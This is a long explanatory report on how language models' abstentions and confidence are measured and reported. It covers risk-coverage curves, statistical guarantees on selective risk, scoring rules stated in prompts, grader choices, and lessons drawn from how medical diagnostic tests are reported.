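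The best way to rank answers can also change from one test to the next. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared models' checks of their own answers with token probabilities. On one set of science questions, Qwen-7B could answer 0.9% of the questions at a 10% risk when ranked by average token probability, and 46.3% when ranked by its own checks. On questions about common misconceptions, a different way of combining token probabilities beat self-checking.

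Small changes in how the question is worded can also change a model's stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about its confidence in equivalent ways, such as the chance of being wrong instead of right. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the confidence crossed a cutoff of 0.8. Models also tend to give round numbers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training reward to discourage this, because a model that only outputs 80%, 90% or 95% gives a user three cutoffs to choose from.

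#### What outsiders can obtain

Anyone who can query a commercial model can ask for a stated confidence, and can repeat a question to see how often the answers agree. Whether token probabilities are available depends on the provider and the model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used stated confidence alone for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders can't fully control the agreement between repeated answers. Meyer and colleagues couldn't set Sonnet 5's temperature, which determines how much repeated answers vary, so they used the provider's default.

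The company that trained a model can use all three sources, so it could choose the best one for each model and publish a curve that outsiders would struggle to match.

### Curves for recent language models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not include a risk-coverage curve with the factuality results for Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI reports Astra's error rates at several reasoning settings, but these points don't form a risk-coverage curve because changing the setting changes the answers themselves as well as how readily the model gives them.

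Outside researchers have drawn curves for some of these companies' earlier models. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 questions covering learning, attention, social reasoning and other skills. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gives four levels of confidence. Four of the curves include these points:

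| Model | Selective risk at full coverage | Selective risk at half coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.7% | 29.0% |

When the four models answered every question, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest errors, but at half coverage it made more than twice as many as Sonnet. It kept almost all of its answers, and those it withdrew were right just as often as those it kept. A user who can accept abstentions would therefore choose a different model from one who can't.

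DeepSeek-R1's curve is reversed because the answers it withdrew were right 98.6% of the time, compared with 25.3% for those it kept. Reversing its confidence values would give an AUROC of about 0.97, the best in the study, so the model may have used the labels the wrong way round. A developer who used those values to choose which answers to show customers, without first drawing the curve, would have shown them mostly errors.

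Four levels of confidence allow only four real cutoffs, so many points on these curves depend on how the analyst orders tied answers. Meyer and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every possible order. For stated confidence, they report an area under the curve of 0.009 for both models. For Sonnet 5, a perfect ranking would have given about 0.003 and a random one 0.081.

Agreement produces a much worse curve on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 people each ran models from the older GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question. Some of the questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its risk at full coverage was 52%, so abstaining on the other 23% of cases lowered the risk by only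 four points.

GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step. Its risk fell from 42% at full coverage to 28% on the 59% of cases with high agreement. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more consistently than GPT-4.1 mini, but its consistency was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Long answers can also have risk-coverage curves, based on individual claims instead of whole answers. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) plots the share of false claims against the amount of information a system retains as it makes doubtful claims vaguer. Writing a confidence threshold into the prompt could not replace this method, because thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 gave similar results.

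### Guarantees on selective risk

A risk-coverage curve shows a model's results on one test. Some buyers will want an assurance that selective risk will stay below a limit, which statistical methods can provide under certain conditions.

The simplest method uses two sets of questions. The developer picks a cutoff on the first set, freezes it, and counts the errors on the second. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does this with Clopper-Pearson bounds, a standard way to calculate how high a true error rate could plausibly be. If a model answers 500 of the second set's questions and gets 10 wrong, its observed risk is 2%, and the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true selective risk at that cutoff is below about 3.4%.

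The bound, *b*, is the risk at which the chance of seeing so few errors is δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For *n* answers with no errors, *b* is 1 − δ^(1/*n*). At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so Model A's three correct answers at the top of its list guarantee only that its risk there is below about 63%. To guarantee a risk below 1%, a developer would need 299 answers without an error.

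Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches for the cutoff and calculates the guarantee on the same questions. Trying many cutoffs raises the chance that one looks good by luck, so the method divides δ among the cutoffs it tries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they asked for a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier answered about 79% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, they guaranteed a risk of at most 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five.

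Guaranteeing a low risk requires giving up coverage. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof that if a model would be wrong on a share μ of all questions and the risk limit is α, any method that works for every kind of data must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of those questions. For example, a model that is wrong on 40% of questions must abstain on at least a third of them to reduce its risk to 10%, even with a perfect ranking.

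#### Conformal abstention

Many recent guarantees for language models are called conformal abstention. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses the term for methods that abstain from uncertain answers to keep an error rate under certified control. Like the methods above, these methods set a cutoff using questions with known answers.

A buyer offered such a guarantee should ask which error rate it covers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that one form limits errors as a share of all questions, not as a share of answered questions (the selective risk). If a supplier guarantees errors on at most 5% of all questions and its model answers only 10% of them, half of the answers customers see could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

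#### When live questions differ from test questions

These guarantees assume that the test questions and live questions come from the same source in the same proportions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the newest papers on them, still relies on an assumption of this kind.

A change in the mix of questions alone can break the guarantee. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of its answers to easy questions and 20% of its answers to hard ones. If hard questions make up 10% of those it answers in the test, its selective risk is 3.8%. If they make up 40% of those it answers in live use, the risk rises to 9.2% with the same model and cutoff. A separate guarantee for each type of question would still hold if the mix changed, but the developer would need enough test questions of every type.

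Terven and colleagues tested how well a cutoff works on new questions. They trained a selector to estimate the chance that an answer from the open model Qwen3-14B was right, and adjusted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The selector released an answer only if that estimate was at least 65%. On new TriviaQA questions, 16% of the released answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, 46% were wrong, more than the 35% the cutoff was supposed to allow. Some of that increase may come from automatic grading, which marked some valid answers wrong.

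In deployment, questions can also come with misleading information. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave small open models passages to answer from and told them to abstain if the passages weren't sufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 42% when Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer. A company that tested its system only with missing information would set a cutoff that looked safe but failed when a search returned a misleading page.

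Commercial models also change, sometimes without the customer doing anything. A new version can change both the answers and the confidence values, so a buyer who relies on a guarantee needs to repeat the test after each update, using recent questions from its own users.

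## Testing whether a model abstains when the scoring rule tells it to

A cutoff on confidence values controls abstention from outside the model. A buyer could also state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose testing models this way in their 2026 paper in *Nature*. They call a question "open rubric" if the prompt explains how the grader will score errors and abstentions.

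Exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers, and students who know about the deduction guess less. Benchmarks that penalise errors usually apply the penalty after the model has answered, so the model can't take it into account.

### The wording of the rule

Moon (2026) reproduces the prompt wording in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. For an answering threshold of 75%, the question is followed by the instruction "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%." A second sentence explains that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. When errors carry no penalty, the instruction is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure", with a warning that an abstention counts as incorrect.

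The rule gives credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, but the incentive is the same. At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four gives 1, 0 and −3, so the rule is equivalent to an error penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues preferred the version with credit because it is easier to follow.

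A tester can run the same questions at several thresholds. A model that follows the rule will answer everything at a threshold of zero and abstain more as the threshold rises. The researchers hope developers could then compete on accuracy without training their models to guess all the time.

### Four frontier models under a stated rule

The SimpleQA results given earlier for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from runs without a stated scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues also ran all 4,326 questions under scoring rules with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The whole experiment cost about $2,800 in model fees.

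They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two responses agree. If the responses agree, it gives the first one; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows each model's results with and without this check. The error rates come from rounded scores, so they could be off by about a point.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Error rate, no rule | Accuracy, "never abstain" |
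|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

With no scoring rule stated, the check removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but lowered its accuracy by ten points. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave the check out. When told never to abstain, all four models gained a little accuracy.

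Under that instruction, though, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model used the check to pick the better of its two responses instead. The small gains therefore came from having a second attempt. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's net score from 43 to 52, so penalising errors after the test would also have favoured it.

The stated rule changed how the models behaved. The next table gives their scores without the check, in points per 100 questions. The last column gives a rough estimate of what each model would have scored if it had ignored the rule, calculated by applying a penalty of 9 to its results from the run with no rule.

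| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 | Penalty 9, ignoring the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 46 | −5 | −150 | −180 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 18 | −31 | −134 | −350 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 22 | −17 | −119 | −370 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 14 | −20 | −101 | −230 |

At a penalty of 9, the rule cut the losses of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by more than half. But all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

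Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the four models at the first three penalties and the worst at 9. To score −150, it must have answered at least 17% of the questions wrongly, although at a penalty of 9 a model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A buyer relying on the results without a stated rule would have chosen it at every penalty, which would have been the wrong choice for a product that states a penalty of 9.

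A negative score doesn't show whether the model overestimated its chance of being right or estimated it well and answered anyway.

### How the prompt reversed a ranking

Kalai and colleagues also reran the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, this time with the "never abstain" instruction as well as without a rule.

| | GPT-5-mini, no rule | GPT-5-mini, "never abstain" | o4-mini, no rule | o4-mini, "never abstain" |
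|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Error rate | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstention rate | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Without a scoring rule, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy is 1.6 points higher. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance.

This is also a better test of guessing than comparing two models, because only the prompt changed. GPT-5-mini answered 62 more questions per hundred but got only 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. Its accuracy in the first test was low mostly because it declined to answer questions it would have got wrong.

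Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar effect. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to guess, which cut GPT-5's lead over it from 12 points to 4.

A prompt can also push a model toward abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions. With an added instruction to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, it answered 29%. Its error rate fell from about 52% to 6%, but its accuracy also fell, from about 45% to 23%. With the same instruction, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2% of the questions.

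An accuracy figure therefore describes a model together with a prompt. Without the prompt, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it couldn't answer the questions or because it was allowed to abstain. A developer could also report an improvement over an older model that came entirely from rewording the prompt. A model card should print the full prompt next to the result, including any instructions about reply format, which can affect the result more than the scoring rule does.

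### More abstention without following the threshold

Moon's November 2026 study tested whether models that abstain under a stated rule are following it. It covers 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave them 1,000 short factual questions and used 500 to compare different wordings.

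One added line let the models choose between replying with only an answer and replying "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. A model following the rule would abstain at least as often at the higher threshold, unless the threshold itself changed the model's confidence in its answers.

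The line had a large effect even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, raising abstention from 4% to 54%. Other small changes of wording mattered too:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| A request for a reply of a few words, plus the 75% rule | 9% |
| A paraphrase: answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| The 75% rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
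| The same threshold as a penalty of 3 points per error | 24% |
| A paraphrase that offers "I don't know" and lists the points | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The 75% rule plus the line offering "I abstain" | 91% |

Six of these seven prompts set the same threshold, yet the abstention rate under those six ranges from 9% to 91%. A tester who tried only the last one might conclude that the models were very cautious about errors.

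Abstention was already at 93% at the 50% threshold, so it had little room to rise. Moon addresses this with four other open models, whose abstention rates with the added line were between 38% and 66%. Raising the threshold to 90% increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that abstains on a question at a 50% threshold shouldn't answer it at 90%. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints on average made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%.

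The models' failure can't be due only to poor estimates of their chance of being right. Moon tested this by showing each model its own answer, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, a model that followed the threshold perfectly would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better (Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31), but they still barely changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers.

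### Three things to report

Moon recommends that anyone who tests models with a stated rule report three things:

1. How often the model abstains at each threshold.
2. Whether its decisions respond to the threshold. Coverage should never rise as the threshold rises, and the tester should count questions on which the model abstains at a low threshold and answers at a higher one.
3. Which questions it answers. The tester can compare the accuracy of the answers a model chose to give with the accuracy of the same number of answers picked by a confidence score.

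The third comparison, like a risk-coverage curve, needs an answer to every question. Moon took the missing answers from a run with the "never abstain" instruction. Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess right after each abstention.

A model can do well on one of the three and badly on another. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 75%, Moon's checkpoints answered an average of about 45 of the 500 questions. In the "never abstain" run, they were right on 85% of those 45, compared with 47% of all 500. Picking the 45 answers with the highest confidence scores would have given 87%. The models therefore chose questions they were likely to get right, even though the threshold had almost no effect on them. They also withheld about five out of six of the correct answers they could have given.

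A company that needs a particular threshold may do better by applying it outside the model. Moon converted the checkpoints' confidence scores into probabilities, using questions with known answers, and released only answers above the threshold. Coverage fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon set up the conversion on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, the method released too many answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

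### Evidence from larger models

Moon's main results come from small models, but some larger models do respond to a stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test and told GPT-4o and three large open models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should not have abstained on any question at that threshold.

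Kumaran and colleagues also found evidence that confidence helps cause abstention. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes confident answers from doubtful ones. The model abstained less when they strengthened this pattern and more when they weakened it. A model may therefore use its confidence to decide whether to answer but still be poor at comparing that confidence with a number in the prompt.

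*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded much less to the stakes. It tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with stated penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but abstention rates hardly changed across the range. Also telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

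After the test, Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. All still scored below zero because their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

These models had to work out that a penalty of 3 implies a threshold of 75%, whereas the rule in the *Nature* experiment gives the threshold directly. That might explain why the *Nature* models responded more, but Kalai and colleagues also tried wording with penalties on a small scale and found similar performance. The models also differ, since most of those Wang and colleagues tested are smaller or cheaper versions.

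Zong and colleagues varied the stakes for GPT-5 mini more drastically, using a prompt that also offers points for saying "I don't know":

| Points for correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Wrong share of answers given | Share of would-be errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never | 28.5% | 77.6% |

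Multiplying the error penalty by 100 had almost no effect. Offering 40 points for "I don't know" had a large effect, but the model still didn't maximise its score. No answer could earn more than 1 point, so always abstaining would have scored highest, yet the model gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it was capable of giving.

These studies suggest that stated stakes can affect abstention but don't control it reliably. They tested models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A developer can check whether a newer model does by running the test at two or more thresholds with at least two wordings.

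Training a model to follow the rule may not remove its sensitivity to wording. Moon trained OLMo 3, one of the small open models, to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered about 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 90%.

### Users who state no penalty

People rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe to take together won't add that the model should abstain below 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though this is hard to score.

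Results with a stated rule are more relevant to companies that build products on a model, because they can put a rule in the instructions sent with every question. Even for them, results without a rule are a useful baseline. A model could abstain correctly whenever a test states a penalty and still guess freely in normal conversation, so a developer that published only results with a stated rule would leave out what most users experience.

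### Hedged answers

A hedged answer doesn't fit neatly into any of the three grades. Kalai and colleagues say they deliberately kept the grades simple and that better handling of hedged answers would be desirable. SimpleQA's grader ignores hedges, so a tentative mistake loses as many points as a confident one, whatever the penalty.

How a grader counts hedged answers can change a score considerably. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gives 600 correct answers without hedging, gives 150 wrong answers without hedging, and abstains on 150. It hedges on the other 100, and 40 of those answers are correct.

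| Treatment of hedged answers | Accuracy | Error rate | Points per 100 questions at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the answer and ignore the hedge | 64% | 21% | 1 |
| Count as abstentions | 60% | 15% | 15 |

Testers can grade a hedged answer as if it had no hedge, which suits a product that copies only the answer into a database. Counting it as an abstention better fits a person who looks up anything the model sounds unsure about. If testers grade hedged answers separately, readers can calculate the score either way.

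### What counts as an abstention

Graders can also disagree about whether a model abstained. Moon compared three graders. The main one was an AI model that used SimpleQA's grading instructions and judged replies by their meaning. The second was a different AI model given the same instructions. The third was a program that counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence included a phrase such as "I don't know".

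| Grader | Agreement with main grader on abstentions | Agreement with main grader on correctness | Agreement with checked labels on 240 random replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI grader | – | – | 97.1% |
| Second AI grader | 97.5% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| Phrase-matching program | 93.8% | 92.9% | 83.8% |

For the last column, Moon labelled the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and settled any disagreements with a second set of labels from Claude.

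The two AI graders agree closely, but the averages hide large differences for some models. The main grader and the program disagreed about whether the released version of OLMo 3 had abstained in 207 of 1,000 replies. In 143 of those, the main grader found that the reply gave no real answer, although its first sentence didn't say so. At a penalty of 3, the model scored −23 points per 100 questions with the main grader's abstentions and −54 with the program's. Most of that gap came from how they counted abstentions. For another version of OLMo 3, the main grader put the abstention rate at 20% and the program at 1%.

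The choice of grader also affected one of Moon's conclusions. With the main grader, models were slightly more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold, but that relationship disappeared with the program. Moon advises testers to state how they identify abstentions and to repeat important comparisons with a second grader they have checked.

A grader may also count a reply as an abstention when a length limit cuts it off. An early training version of SmolLM3 scored about 16 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 3, while all 12 main checkpoints scored below zero. But the early version hit the length limit on 99% of its replies, often before giving an answer, and the grader counted many of those replies as abstentions.

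## Lessons from the reporting of medical tests

A blood test or a scan can also be right, wrong or inconclusive, and medical researchers have spent decades working out how to report all three. Some of their conventions and some of their mistakes carry over directly to language models.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the illness who test negative. Either one is easy to maximise alone, because a test that comes back positive for everyone has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 10% of patients are ill, a test that comes back negative for everyone is 90% accurate but misses every case.

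The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity together. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) also explains that a test is worthless when ill people are no more likely to test positive than healthy ones. A sensitivity of 70% may sound respectable, but a test that combines it with a specificity of 30% is worthless, because 70% of ill people and 70% of healthy people test positive.

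Many tests measure an amount and then apply a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff finds more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cutoff, so readers can see how a different cutoff would have performed. The area under this curve is the AUROC, used earlier to judge models' confidence values. Unlike a risk-coverage curve, an ROC curve stays the same when the share of ill patients changes, as long as the mix of patients within the ill and healthy groups stays the same.

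### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

Prevalence is the share of people in a group who are ill. The table shows a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity applied to 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Ill patients who test positive | Healthy patients who test positive | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

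The same thing happens when a model has to recognise questions it can't answer. *MARO* (2026) tested systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, 90 answerable from the reports and 10 not. One system declined all 10 unanswerable questions, a sensitivity of 100%. In its first run it also declined 18 of the 90 answerable ones, a specificity of 80%, so only 10 of its 28 refusals (36%) were warranted.

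Tests often include a far higher proportion of unanswerable questions than a product would receive. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 questions from a benchmark called AbstentionBench, and 44.7% of them were unanswerable. On that set, 88% of abstentions would be correct for a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity. In a product where 2% of questions were unanswerable, the figure for the same model would be 16%.

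Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the patients studied. The FDA warns about spectrum bias, which arises when a study includes very healthy and very ill people but leaves out patients who are hard to diagnose. Question sets can have the same flaw. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, classifiers that read small models' internal activity recognised unanswerable questions with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the SelfAware question set. Their AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.73 on real questions from Reddit users, some of which rested on a false premise. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are easier to spot from their wording, since a program that used only the words in each question scored 0.87 on SelfAware and 0.59 on the Reddit questions.

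### Inconclusive results

Suppose 100 ill patients take a test that detects 80 of them, misses 5 and is inconclusive for 15. If researchers drop the inconclusive results, sensitivity is 80 out of 85, or 94%. If they keep all 100 patients, it is 80%. A language model's accuracy differs in the same way depending on whether it is calculated over only the questions the model answers or over all questions.

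Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, give a real example, in which doctors used CT scans to look for bladder cancer:

| Scan result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The scan's apparent quality depends on how the middle row is treated. The first two rows below are the published figures, and the other two follow from the same counts.

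| How inconclusive scans count | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| As positive | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| As negative | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| As errors | 88% | 83% | 56% |

Leaving out inconclusive results makes the scan look almost perfect. Shinkins and colleagues prefer to count them as positive here, because doctors would send those patients for further examination anyway. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the most conservative approach, called "intention to diagnose".

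Researchers who leave out inconclusive results can report the test yield, the share of results that were conclusive, as a warning. They can also report "effectiveness", the share of all results that were correct. For the CT scans, the yield was 85% and the effectiveness was 84%. For a language model, yield corresponds to coverage and effectiveness to accuracy.

Medical researchers and AI companies therefore tend to make opposite mistakes. Medical studies that drop inconclusive results hide how often the test gives doctors no answer, while AI companies that report only accuracy hide how often the model gives people wrong answers. Shinkins and colleagues also doubt that adding an unfamiliar statistic is enough, because many readers will look only at the ones they know. A developer who puts accuracy in a headline and the error rate in an appendix should expect many readers to look only at the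 accuracy.

About 9% of patients with inconclusive scans had cancer, compared with 20% of all patients and under 2% of those with a negative scan, so an inconclusive result still gave some information about a patient's risk. A developer can similarly learn from a model's abstentions by checking whether the withheld answers would have been right.

Shinkins and colleagues distinguish a valid inconclusive result, where the test worked but gave no clear answer, from an invalid one, such as one from a contaminated urine sample. A language model's reply of "I don't know" is a valid inconclusive result, while a reply blocked by a safety filter or cut off by a length limit is an invalid one.

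### What the guidelines ask for

Medical researchers have had a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy) since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) expanded it to 30 items. Item 15 covers how researchers handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* gives a model example from a study of appendicitis, in which researchers counted an indeterminate result as negative if the patient had the disease.

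STARD-AI (2025) extends the checklist to diagnostic tests that use AI. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* argued that much of the evidence for such tests had been published without AI-specific reporting guidance, which made studies hard to compare. The finished guideline builds on the 2015 items, including the one on indeterminate results, and adds items on data, the AI system and fairness. It covers diagnostic studies, so it doesn't apply to a general factuality benchmark.

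The FDA's guidance is more detailed, although it isn't binding. The agency tells companies not to discard equivocal results, and suggests calculating every measure twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. It also asks for the number of equivocal results among patients with and without the condition. Companies should report how many people they planned to test, how many they tested, and how many they left out of the analysis. They should also give the fraction behind each percentage, such as 490/500. Readers can use these counts to recalculate any measure.

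Shinkins and colleagues ask studies to report the causes and frequency of invalid results separately from valid inconclusive results, and to report the latter on their original scale before any categories are merged. Merging can greatly change a test's measured accuracy. In a study of MRI scans for torn knee cartilage, specificity ranged from 94% to 47% depending on which of five grades counted as positive.

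Calculating results twice would also work for hedged answers. Another system in *MARO* mostly hedged on the unanswerable questions, acknowledging the gap and then supplying related information. The system looks careful if hedges count as abstentions and overconfident if they count as answers.

### Abstaining as a test the model runs on itself

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) hold in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* that a model should abstain when its answer would be incorrect. On this view, abstaining works like a medical test in which the condition to detect is a wrong answer and an abstention is a positive result.

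The next table estimates the four outcomes for GPT-5-mini on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. It combines the two runs by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, one with no scoring rule and one in which the model had to guess. The estimate assumes that the model would have given the same answers in both runs, and that it would have got wrong the few questions it still didn't answer when it had to guess.

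| | Would have been wrong | Would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 574 | 58 |
| Answered | 208 | 160 |

Three measures follow:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld, 574 out of 782, or 73%.
- **Specificity** is the share of would-be correct answers that it gave, 160 out of 218, also 73%.
- **Abstention precision** is the share of abstentions that prevented an error, 574 out of 632, or 91%.

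The precision is high largely because the questions are hard enough that the model would have been wrong on 78% of them. On an easier set where it would have been wrong on 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of only 23%. About three in four abstentions would withhold a correct answer, so users would probably find the model annoying.

### Unanswerable questions

Other benchmarks test whether a model abstains when a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise. Others omit essential information, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark's definition of abstention is broad enough to include replies that correct a false premise.

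Their main measure, abstention recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It is another name for sensitivity.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |

The first three models have almost the same accuracy but very different recall. s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in reasoning, was five points more accurate than the original, but its abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 28 points lower.

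Abstention precision, the share of abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, was close to 100% on most of the data sets, so Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall. Precision is likely to be lower in a product that receives few unanswerable questions.

An AI model decided whether each reply was an abstention, and its prompt included the label for whether abstaining was correct. A medical reviewer would notice this weakness. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains that STARD 2015 asks researchers to report whether the people reading a test were masked, because knowing the patient's condition can influence the reading. The AI judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

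#### Newer results

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on parts of the same benchmark. FreshQA includes questions whose answers have recently changed, and QAQA includes questions with false premises.

| Test and measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, accuracy | 64% | 70% | 82% |
| FreshQA, abstention recall | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| FreshQA, abstention precision | 77% | 77% | 100% |
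| QAQA, accuracy | 57% | 65% | 78% |
| QAQA, abstention recall | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| QAQA, abstention precision | 83% | 74% | 88% |

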